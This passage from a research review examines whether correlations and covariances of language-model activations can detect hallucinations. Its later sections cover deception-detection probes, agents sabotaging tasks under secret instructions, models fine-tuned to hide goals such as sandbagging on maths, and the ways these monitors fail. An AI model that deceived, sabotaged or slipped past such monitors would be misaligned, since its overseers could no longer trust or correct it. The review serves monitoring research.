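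On TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, these probes performed about as well as probes on the whole activation vector. Large random sets of neurons were also competitive, which suggests that many neurons carry the signal. A property that affects so many neurons will probably change many correlations too, so the success of a correlation probe does not by itself show that the information lies in the relations between neurons.

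A further problem is that the model did not write the answers TruthfulQA supplies. A probe that identifies the false ones has detected a property of text that the model might never have produced itself. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) used two open models to test earlier claims that activations encode truthfulness. It confirmed the claims only in part, and found that generalising to answers written by language models remained difficult. Graph probing needs a similar test on the model's own answers.

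### Images and hallucinations

*Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) extended graph probing to models that take both images and text. It used the hallucination benchmark MHaluBench to test whether correlations between neurons can be used to detect responses that are not grounded in the image. The graph probe was 79% accurate for InternVL3-1B and 91% accurate for both Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. A probe on the average word embedding of the question and answer was 65% to 66% accurate, and one on text length was 50% to 64% accurate.

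These controls show that length and average word meaning don't explain most of the success. But neither baseline uses the image or the model's activations, so the gap doesn't show that correlations are better than first-order statistics. The paper's main benchmark comparison is between a linear probe and a graph neural network, both of which take correlations as input. The graph network was more accurate in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. This is evidence about how to process correlations, but it doesn't test whether they are more useful than first-order statistics.

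Zheng and colleagues did include an activation baseline in their own test on images. They used probes to count the objects in pictures given to two LLaVA models, and graph probing did better than linear probes on activations. This comparison has the same weakness as the others, because the graph probe was nonlinear and the baseline was linear.

The two papers share two authors, so the second is not an independent replication. No other team appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of graph probing.

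### Silencing the most connected neurons

Correlations could predict perplexity even if the model did not use them. To test whether it does, Zheng and colleagues looked for hub neurons, which have unusually strong correlations with many others. One measure, used by He and colleagues, is the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's correlations. In Qwen2.5 models, many of the same hubs appear across different inputs. Silencing the top 1% of neurons by this kind of measure cut accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, by 45% to 70%. In the smallest model, which has 896 neurons per layer, the top 1% is about nine neurons per layer.

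It is unclear whether these figures are relative falls or percentage points, but relative falls are more plausible. If the damaged models were guessing and scored 25%, relative falls of 45% and 70% would imply original scores of about 45% and 83%, a reasonable range for models of these sizes.

The experiment shows that the models need these neurons, but it doesn't establish Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the models use the information in the correlations. Silencing a neuron removes its average activation and everything it contributes at each token, as well as its correlations.

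A better test would hold each hub neuron at its average activation. This removes the neuron's variance, and therefore its correlations with other neurons, but keeps the constant part of its contribution. If accuracy stayed high, the damage in the original experiment must have come from losing that constant. If accuracy fell, the result would still be ambiguous, because holding the neuron constant also removes its individual values.

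The constant part could matter because language models have a few outlier dimensions, which are neurons with far larger values than the rest. Zheng and colleagues cite work on these "rogue dimensions" to support a general point about sparsity, but do not report whether their hubs are the same neurons.

Outlier neurons can become hubs if several of them have very large activations on the same token. Large activations alone aren't enough, since correlation ignores scale. Suppose two neurons have independent activations with variance one throughout a text of 500 tokens, except that both reach 100 on the first token. That token alone raises their correlation from about 0 to 0.95. The correlation would be 0.97 in a text of 256 tokens and 0.91 in one of 1,024, so it would also reveal the text's length.

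Some evidence suggests that hubs are not just the most active neurons. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zheng and colleagues set 1% of neurons to zero, choosing them by their correlations, by their activations or at random. Both targeted choices reduced accuracy at counting objects far more than the random one, and choosing by correlations reduced it most. He and colleagues also found that correlation hubs recur across inputs more consistently than neurons chosen by activation. Hubs and outliers could still overlap heavily, but the two lists would be easy to compare directly.

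A large effect from a few neurons isn't unique to correlation hubs. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* that altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities. Zheng and colleagues themselves fixed individual neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B at values between −2 and 2 and recorded how the model's answers changed. They found one neuron whose value affected answers to science and maths questions 3.57 times as much as answers to social science questions. This is evidence about individual activations, and the neuron's effect is probably somewhat exaggerated because they chose it after testing many.

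### Other ways to find groups of neurons

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also looks for groups of neurons that work together, but uses independent component analysis, a standard technique in brain imaging. This technique removes the correlations between signals, then looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible, so it goes beyond second-order statistics. The researchers extracted ten template networks from a group of texts and counted how often similar networks appeared in individual texts.

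Across four kinds of text, their tables show 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, so recurring networks are common only in the smallest model. Liu and colleagues think that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few to describe them, and they may be right. The criterion for a match was also lenient, because two networks of 60 neurons almost qualify if they share 20. Liu and colleagues also report that masking key networks, which typically contain less than 2% of the neurons, severely reduced performance. This experiment has the same limitation as silencing hubs.

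*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts neurons and texts into matching groups. It averages the absolute value of each neuron's activations over a text, then groups neurons that are unusually active on the same texts. Two neurons can therefore belong to the same group even if they are never active on the same token. The method would put texts A and B from the earlier example in the same group, because averaging discards which neurons are active together on each token, and that is what distinguishes the two texts.

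Correlations across many examples can also describe a model's general organisation. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), neurons selective for the same semantic role, such as who performed an action, had an average correlation of about 0.24, compared with 0.10 for neurons selective for different roles. The difference is modest, and the selection method, principal component analysis, tends to pick out neurons that vary together. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* built co-activation networks for two small Gemma 3 models from a million tokens of text, and found hubs and modules like those in the brain's cortex. The nodes are features extracted by a separate neural network, and each layer has one co-activation network for all the text rather than one for each text.

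The strongest causal evidence that small groups of neurons work together comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For ten million prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated each neuron's influence on the next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction. They kept the five most influential neurons per layer for each prompt and looked for neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies. A clustering algorithm then divided these neurons into communities.

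One community contains six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. Removing all six changed the model's predictions substantially, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how much the probabilities changed) of 4.99. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only those six neurons and four generally active ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, mostly preserved the predictions, with a median divergence of 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so a search that tested neurons individually could have missed them.

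These tests are much more informative than silencing hubs, because they show that a group is necessary and, within its layers, nearly sufficient. Shilov and colleagues also separate out 17 neurons that rank among the most influential on over 20% of prompts. These neurons would otherwise appear connected to everything. A similar control would help with the hubs in graph probing.

However, the communities come from shared influence on predictions at a single token per prompt, not from correlated activations over a text. Two neurons can be highly correlated because they respond to the same words, even if neither affects the prediction, and a method based on influence would leave both out. The communities explain at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of new prompts, and at least 12 layers' contributions for 3.3%.

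## Can the spread of a response's activations show that an answer is wrong?

In some narrow settings, such as arithmetic, the spread of a response's activations can show that an answer is wrong, but the evidence for a general detector is weak. Several methods use a Gram matrix to measure this spread as a single number, and treat a wide spread as a sign of a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported output. Unlike the probes on neuron correlations in the previous section, these methods have no weights to train. However, the number also varies with the response's length, repetition and subject, often more than it varies with whether the answer is true.

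### Volume, evenness and disagreement

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check* (2024), introduced the hidden score. For a text of T tokens whose Gram matrix G has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_T, it is

(1/T) log det G = (1/T) Σ_i log λ_i.

The determinant of G is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the token vectors, so the hidden score measures volume. The tokens come from both the prompt and the response, and the method does not subtract the mean.

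Matrix entropy instead measures how even the eigenvalues are. It equals −Σ_i q_i log q_i, where q_i is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It is 0 if one direction accounts for everything and log T if all T directions contribute equally. The table gives both numbers for three texts of two tokens each.

| Activation vectors | Eigenvalues of G | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
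|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), (0, 1) | 16, 1 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| (2, 0), (0, 2) | 4, 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| (4, 0), (0, 4) | 16, 16 | 2.77 | 0.69 |

The first two texts have the same volume but differ in evenness. Doubling every activation in the second text gives the third, which has a larger volume and the same evenness.

The EigenScore, the *INSIDE* score described earlier, measures disagreement among sampled answers. Chen and colleagues compute it as (1/K) log det(Σ + 0.001·I), where K is the number of answers, Σ is the answers' K × K matrix and I is the identity matrix. If two answers have the vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), the eigenvalues of Σ are 2 and 2, and the score is 0.69. If both answers have the first vector, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the score is −2.76.

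The added 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite when answers are identical. If the model writes the same answer twice, the second copy adds an eigenvalue of zero, which contributes log 0.001, or about −6.9, to the sum. For short answers, the EigenScore therefore depends heavily on how many differently worded answers the model produced, a count that doesn't require activations.

The hidden score and matrix entropy also do not depend on the direction of the activations. Rotating all of a text's activation vectors together leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can completely change a linear probe's score. If true and false answers differ in the direction of their activations but not in their spread, neither measure can separate them.

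### The results from 2024

Chen and colleagues compared the EigenScore with two simpler measures: the perplexity of the model's answer, and lexical similarity, which is how much the sampled answers overlap in wording. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers from LLaMA-7B.

| Dataset | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
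| Natural Questions | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |

The EigenScore did clearly better on CoQA and SQuAD, where answers are longer, but had no advantage on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words. The comparison slightly favours the EigenScore, because it was the only method for which Chen and colleagues also truncated extreme activations. When they added truncation to lexical similarity on CoQA, that method's AUROC rose to 0.766, which reduced the EigenScore's lead from 0.056 to 0.038.

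Truncating extreme activations was meant to help the EigenScore detect confident errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, but it raised the score's AUROC by only about 0.01.

The hidden score needs only one response, but it performed poorly in its first tests. Sriramanan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58 with three models on FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages in which people marked the errors. The AUROC was 0.54 on Llama-2-7B's own summaries in RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that people checked against source documents. It was 0.51 on passages with artificially inserted errors, where a score based on the entropy of the model's token predictions reached 0.77.

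The same paper's attention score, which averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, worked better. It reached 0.68 to 0.72 on FAVA-Annotation.

### Five kinds of bad answer

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested what affects these numbers. They wrote questions with numerical answers in three subjects: multiplying whole numbers, dating historical events, and counting how often a word appears in a sequence. A correct response followed a fixed template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

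They then altered the responses in five ways, one at a time:

- **Correctness:** they added a whole number to the answer or subtracted one, using larger numbers for more severe errors.
- **Confidence:** they inserted a word such as "probably" or "maybe".
- **Relevance:** they paired the response with a different question.
- **Coherence:** they repeated the response several times with conflicting answers.
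- **Completeness:** they cut the response short.

They fed each question and response to Llama 3.1 8B, which had not written the responses, and recorded its activations. The first table gives AUROC for detecting the most severe numerical errors.

| Statistic | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
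| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

For the smallest errors in multiplication, the hidden score still reached 0.88. In counting, it was close to guessing for errors of every severity, even though each figure comes from whichever of the 32 layers worked best. The best layer also varied. For the hidden score, it was layer 30 for multiplication, 16 for history and 14 for counting.

The second table shows the other four alterations, with the subjects combined.

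| Alteration | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means an incoherent response had a lower hidden score than a correct one 97% of the time. A detector that flags high scores would therefore rate incoherent responses as the most trustworthy. Matrix entropy, computed from the same eigenvalues, detected them perfectly. Yeats and colleagues conclude that different statistics capture different kinds of hallucination.

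### Repetition and length

A simpler explanation is that the statistics responded to repeated words and length. The determinant of a Gram matrix is the product, over all tokens, of the squared distance from each token's vector to the space spanned by the vectors before it. The hidden score is therefore the average logarithm of these squared distances. It measures how much each token adds beyond the earlier ones.

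For example, a text with the activation vectors (2, 0, ½, 0) and (0, 2, 0, ½) has a hidden score of 1.45 and a matrix entropy of 0.69. Repeating the text with small changes could add the vectors (2, 0, −½, 0) and (0, 2, 0, −½). These lie close to the old ones, so the hidden score falls to 0.69. Matrix entropy rises to 0.92 because the longer text's activations can spread over more directions. Yeats and colleagues found the same pattern in incoherent responses, which repeat themselves. Incomplete responses are shorter and show the opposite pattern, with higher hidden scores and lower matrix entropy.

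Repetition could also explain why the hidden score detected irrelevant responses so well. A correct response quotes the question in the prompt, so many of its words appear twice, while an irrelevant response quotes a different question and contains more new words. The hidden score detected irrelevance best at the first layer, where activation vectors still mostly reflect the individual words, which suggests it was responding to the wording rather than to anything the model had computed about relevance.

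Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, found a similar problem with detectors based on the eigenvalues or singular values of attention matrices. Controlling for response length reduced AUROC by up to 0.28. Some signal remained, but its direction depended on the dataset. Hallucinations coincided with overly concentrated attention on HaluEval, a general benchmark, and with overly diffuse attention on MedHallu, a medical one. A detector that always treated diffuse attention as a sign of hallucination would do worse than guessing on HaluEval. These results are about attention rather than activation vectors, but they are a reason to doubt that more spread always means more error.

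### Comparing an answer with altered copies

The results with all subjects combined were poor for a different reason. In the experiment, scores differed much more between subjects than between true and false answers. Suppose that in multiplication true answers score 1.0 and false answers 1.2, while in history they score 2.0 and 2.2. The score separates true from false perfectly within each subject, but when the subjects are combined, false multiplication answers score below true history answers, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

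Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each response with altered copies of itself. They made six copies by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to the answer and computed the statistic f for each. If the copies' values have mean μ and standard deviation s, the original response's corrected score is (f − μ)/s. A correct answer should have a much lower f than its altered copies, whereas a wrong answer's f should be similar to that of other wrong answers. For example, if μ = 1.20 and s = 0.05, a response with f = 1.00 gets a corrected score of −4, and one with f = 1.18 gets −0.4.

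With all subjects combined, this raised the hidden score's AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96, matrix entropy's from 0.55 to 0.96, and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89.

This is the best evidence here that the spread of activations contains information about correctness. The copies have the same subject and wording as the original and are nearly the same length, so those factors can't explain the result. But detecting the wrong answers may not require second-order statistics. In a model like Llama, changing the answer does not affect the activations of earlier tokens. If the copies have the same number of tokens, their hidden scores can differ only because of the answer's tokens and any that follow. So a linear probe on the answer's tokens, or the probability the model gives to each version of the answer, might do just as well.

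The correction is also hard to apply more widely. It requires locating the answer, knowing how to alter it, and running the model on every altered copy. Adding 5 to a number is easy, but there is no obvious equivalent for a wrong explanation. Small numerical changes also create a special advantage, because if a response is wrong by 1, one of its copies contains the correct answer.

### Newer scores

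In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) count directions instead of measuring volume. The D-Score is the number of singular values of the activation matrix that are at least 1/τ of the largest, where τ is a chosen constant. Singular values are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues. In the first table, the first text has singular values 4 and 1, and the second has 2 and 2. With τ = 2, the first text has a D-Score of 1 and the second has a D-Score of 2.

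A model processing a false claim may represent both the claim and its own evidence against it. If the evidence lies in new directions and is strong enough, the count goes up. Raimondi and colleagues prove this for the case where those directions are perpendicular to the rest of the representation. The proof does not show that language models represent false claims this way, and a long or varied text could also raise the count. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend reporting results separately for texts of different lengths.

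The D-Score beat the hidden score in all six comparisons. Its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA-Annotation and 0.57 to 0.62 on RAGTruth summaries. The tables reporting these results omit the attention score from *LLM-Check*, which did better than the D-Score with all three models on FAVA-Annotation.

Raimondi and colleagues also tested whether the score works better when the model can recognise the error. They kept only the hallucinations that the model identified when asked directly. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna-7B, but stayed at 0.63 for Llama-2-7B. These results give the theory limited support, particularly since the Llama-3 result comes from only 118 examples.

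In *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) combine the spread of activations with the entropy of the model's token predictions. They measure spread by −log Σ_i q_i², which is closely related to matrix entropy, divide it by log T to reduce the effect of length, and average it over layers. The result, S, is between 0 and 1. Their combined score, GLU, is (1 + S)·R, where R measures uncertainty at the response's least certain tokens, so the spread can at most double R.

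GLU is designed to catch answers that are wrong even though the model is confident about every token. Many of the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave on TriviaQA with low token entropy did have widely spread activations.

Across three models and six datasets, GLU had an average AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.655 for a much simpler score, the average log-probability of the response's tokens. Medina and colleagues report that GLU was best in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but that counts only comparisons with two other methods. Against all four of their baselines, GLU was best or tied for best in nine.

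It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the Gram matrix, because none of the 19 methods they list uses the new token score without the spread factor. The closest test multiplied an older token score, LogTokU, by the same factor, which left the average AUROC at 0.574. They also found that adding the spread worked much worse than multiplying by it, and concluded that multiplication was the source of the gain. This comparison is not good evidence for multiplication, because the additive formula, as written, gives the two terms opposite signs, so a wider spread makes an answer look more reliable.

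### Supervised probes on the same answers

Medina and colleagues also trained probes on labelled answers from three of the datasets. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. Judging by the probes' names, one used the average activation vector and the other used the vector at the end of the response.

| Dataset | GLU, no labels | Probe on the average | Probe on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
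| TruthfulQA | 0.602 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.790 | 0.787 |
| MATH | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.776 |

GLU did slightly better than both probes on general-knowledge and maths questions, even though it needs no labels. But it also uses token probabilities, and on TriviaQA the average log-probability alone reached 0.792. So this comparison doesn't show that the spread of activations is more informative than a first-order statistic.

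The probes did much better on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in that dataset may repeat it with no sign of uncertainty or conflict, so an unsupervised score would have little to detect. A supervised probe can still learn which activations accompany those errors.

On TruthfulQA, Chen and colleagues compared the EigenScore with a supervised method that trains 1,024 classifiers on internal activations. The EigenScore's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.3% as they gave the model more example prompts, compared with 83.3% for the supervised method. The 83.3% was the best validation result from an earlier paper, so the two methods were not tested under the same conditions.

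The best layer and token for a linear probe also differ between models, which makes a fair comparison harder. In *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025), the best position for Mistral-7B on questions about films was the first response token at layer 14. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that position gave an AUROC about 0.07 lower than each model's own best position. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained a network on the activations of many layers and tokens at once, and this network consistently outperformed the single-position probes across 15 combinations of model and dataset.

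### Other languages and datasets

Supervised detectors also lose accuracy when the subject or language changes. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on features from six language models and tested the detectors in English and Arabic. The features included the similarity between activation vectors at successive layers, attention patterns and token probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

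| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on TruthfulQA in the other language | Trained on the other Arabic dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | 0.719 | 0.584 | – |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.745 | 0.626 | 0.676 |
| HalluScore, Arabic | 0.681 | – | 0.699 |

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. A detector for Phi-4-mini worked as well on Arabic answers when trained on English as when trained on Arabic, with an AUROC of 0.78 in both cases. For Silma, an Arabic-focused model, training on English instead of Arabic lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues had already rescaled the features separately for each language, so a simple shift in feature values can't explain the failure.

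*MULTIHALUDET*, the supervised detector that summarises each layer's activation vector by statistics such as kurtosis, reached an AUROC of up to 0.986 on English data. Alvi and colleagues also report good results after translating the questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic. In their version of TriviaQA, however, the correct answers come from the dataset and the wrong ones from a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. A detector could score well by recognising Gemma's writing style, and translation might preserve some of that style.

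*OpenHalDet* avoids this by having each model write all the answers to be judged, both right and wrong. It compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including the EigenScore and several supervised probes. Detectors with access to a model's internal activations achieved some of the best results but did not reliably beat simpler methods, and the best detector depended on the task and the model.

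## Can second-order statistics reveal deception or hidden intent?

In the most direct test so far, a probe that uses covariances detected sabotage by one large model much better than a linear probe did. The two probes performed similarly on most other large models, and the covariance probe had no advantage at detecting hidden goals. It also used more tokens and more weights than the linear probe, so even its large gain on the one model may not come from covariance. Other methods use second-order statistics to find abnormal inputs without labels. Some use covariance to locate a difference that a linear probe trained on labels could also find.

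### Linear deception probes and how they fail

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set the benchmark for first-order methods in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations when the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in realistic scenarios, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation. The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

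The training data pair the same factual statement with both instructions. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe doesn't use the last five tokens of the statement, so it cannot simply learn whether the statement is true and has to detect how the instruction changed the activations. But an instruction to deceive also changes what the text is about. Apollo Research, which developed the 2025 probes, found that its probe gave much lower scores to ordinary responses on unrelated topics, and acknowledged that the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself.

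With the same pair of instructions, a probe that Natarajan and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.984 on one dataset of lies and 0.374 on another, which is worse than guessing. Across 2,000 probes they then trained in different ways, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Instructions written for a particular kind of deception raised the AUROC on the second dataset from 0.374 to 0.697, but the researchers used the test results to pick the best instructions for each dataset.

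Changes of style can be just as damaging. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a later paper on truth probes, reports that they fell to chance on the 27-billion-parameter model. A follow-up post, *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, trained probes on role-play and tested them on deliberate underperformance. In all five models, honest answers scored as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Probes trained and tested on the underperformance data reached 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model, and the post suggests that they may use a shortcut such as formatting.

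These failures seem to come from narrow training data rather than from a limit on what a linear probe can detect. When Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the average AUROC on unseen styles rose to between 0.979 and 0.983. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a linear probe on part of each test dataset, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A second-order probe could hardly improve on that, and it might fail in the same way if trained on the same narrow data as the original probes.

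Kumar found that a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. However, a probe can need several directions without needing products of activations.

### A probe with a mean branch and a covariance branch

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the most direct test of covariance. They trained four kinds of probe on 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the last reply was a knowing falsehood. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict something established earlier in the transcript. Most transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a short reply.

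One of the four is the early-fusion covariance probe, adapted from an unpublished Goodfire implementation related to the covariance pooling described earlier. "Early fusion" means that the probe joins the activation vectors from six layers at the start, after rescaling each one to a standard size. This gives one long vector f_t for each token t. Two learned matrices then project f_t to 64 dimensions.

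The first projection feeds the mean branch, which averages the results over the tokens to give μ. The second gives vectors g_t, and the covariance branch computes

C = (1/n) Σ_t (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ,

where n is the number of tokens and ḡ is the mean of the g_t. The probe mixes C with a small multiple of the identity matrix, to steady the estimate, and takes the matrix square root S. It then computes 256 features z_k = a_kᵀSb_k, where a_k and b_k are learned vectors. The final score is a weighted sum of the 256 covariance features and the 64 entries of μ.

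This design, unlike Goodfire's original, subtracts the mean before computing the covariance. Its mean branch still lets it do anything a linear probe on the averaged f_t can do.

The linear and small nonlinear probes use only the last token. Hollinsworth and colleagues train one for each of the six layers and average the scores. The fourth probe, a small transformer, uses the same tokens and layers as the covariance probe but has no explicit covariance step.

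### Detecting sabotage

In the main test, language models carried out long tasks with software tools, and in some runs they had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers appended a fixed question, such as whether the model had done anything unrequested. They ran each probe once with the answer "No." and once with the answer "Yes.", and used the difference between the two scores.

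The covariance probe therefore measures the spread of activations over the appended question and answer, a few dozen tokens at most, and not over the model's work. Those tokens are identical for every step, so differences in their activations must come from the earlier context. With so few tokens, the 64 × 64 covariance matrix can't have full rank, which is one reason to mix in the identity matrix.

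On most of the larger models, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The main exception was Kimi K3, which the table compares with Nemotron-3 Ultra, the largest model from another family. Recall is the share of steps after the sabotage began that a probe flagged, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps.

| Probe | Tokens used | Weights, Kimi K3 | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Recall, Kimi K3 | Recall, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
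|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last | 43,000 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Small nonlinear | Last | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Covariance | All in the last exchange | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Transformer | All in the last exchange | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the covariance probe caught about four times as much sabotage as the linear probe. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe did best. The covariance probe had the highest recall of the four probes on five of the nine models, including Qwen3.5-397B, where it caught 73.0% of the sabotage and the transformer probe caught 50.3%. In a second set of tasks, the gap on Kimi K3 was even larger. The covariance and transformer probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 whichever question the researchers appended, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the two single-token probes.

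### Did the covariance make the difference?

The transformer did as well as the covariance probe on Kimi K3, so the gain doesn't require an explicit covariance. Both probes use every token in the exchange and combine the layers before scoring, and either feature could explain why they beat the single-token probes. The number of weights is a less likely explanation, because the small nonlinear probe has the most weights.

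The obvious test would be to remove the covariance branch. Because the projection and the classifier are both linear, this would leave an ordinary linear probe on the average of the joined activations. It would use the same tokens and layers as the full probe, so any difference in performance between the two would measure what the covariance adds. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the version with both branches, so the size of that contribution is unknown. The test would also need a nonlinear probe on every token, for the reasons given in the section on tests for added information.

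The single-token probes may also have been at a disadvantage in training. Their loss was still falling at the highest learning rate tried, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a wider search would probably have improved them. They chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and other settings would have raised the AUROC of Kimi K3's nonlinear probe on held-out training-style transcripts from 0.917 to 0.946. That probe was also still improving with more data. Going from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised its AUROC on sabotage by 0.175, compared with 0.002 for the covariance probe.

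Unlike the other models, Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the transcript, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers kept the reasoning for the Nemotron models, the covariance and transformer probes still had no advantage.

On held-out transcripts of the kind used in training, the covariance probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra had an AUROC of 0.998, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.969. Yet the linear probe caught more sabotage. Some of what the covariance probe learned was probably specific to that kind of transcript.

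### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

A monitor could detect much of this sabotage from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that are impossible to identify without knowing what the model believes.

One test used questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. The model was then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The covariance and transformer probes consistently beat the single-token ones. At a threshold fixed in advance, and with the model's reasoning removed, the single-token probes caught at most 42% of the lies on any model. The transformer probe caught 53% to 97% on all but the two weakest models, where it and the covariance probe flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers. When a model always gives the same answer, that answer is usually right, so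 a probe could also do well by recognising that the new answer is wrong, without detecting anything about the model's beliefs.

Another test used false answers to politically sensitive questions. All four probes ranked false answers above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. But with thresholds set on the training data, only the covariance and transformer probes caught all of Kimi K3's false answers, and they flagged no honest ones. The nonlinear probe caught 43% of the false answers and the linear probe 17%.

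The test closest to hidden intent used eight versions of one model, each fine-tuned to pursue a secret goal, such as inventing citations, and to deny it. Each version also truthfully denied having the other goals, so the probes had to separate lies from honest denials. The table gives the median AUROC over the eight versions, along with three individual results.

| Probe | Median | Secretly assumes the user is a woman | Secretly assumes the user is a man | Deliberately fails at maths |
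|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Small nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Covariance | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Transformer | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The covariance probe had no overall advantage. Asking the model whether it had been truthful worked just as well, with a median of 0.91 when its answer was scored by the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

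All four probes did badly on the version that deliberately fails at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this version may not represent itself as having the goal unless the context brings it up. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the transformer's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. If the model does not represent the goal at that moment, switching from first-order to second-order statistics won't help.

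The appended question may have hidden an advantage of using more tokens. A comparison with earlier work on seven of the eight versions left out the question and kept the model's reasoning. The transformer then had a median of 0.94, compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for linear probes on single layers. The comparison includes no result for the covariance probe, so it supports using more tokens and layers but gives no evidence for or against using covariance.

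Harmful intent also doesn't always involve concealment. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared a deceptive version of Mistral 7B with one trained to rationalise its own hostility. In the middle layers, an intent probe flagged the deceptive version 96% of the time. It flagged the self-justifying version 21% of the time and an honest baseline 33% of the time, so it could not reliably tell those two apart. A better deception probe might have the same problem, because the self-justifying model may not represent its behaviour as deceptive.

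### The effective rank of models trained to be wrong

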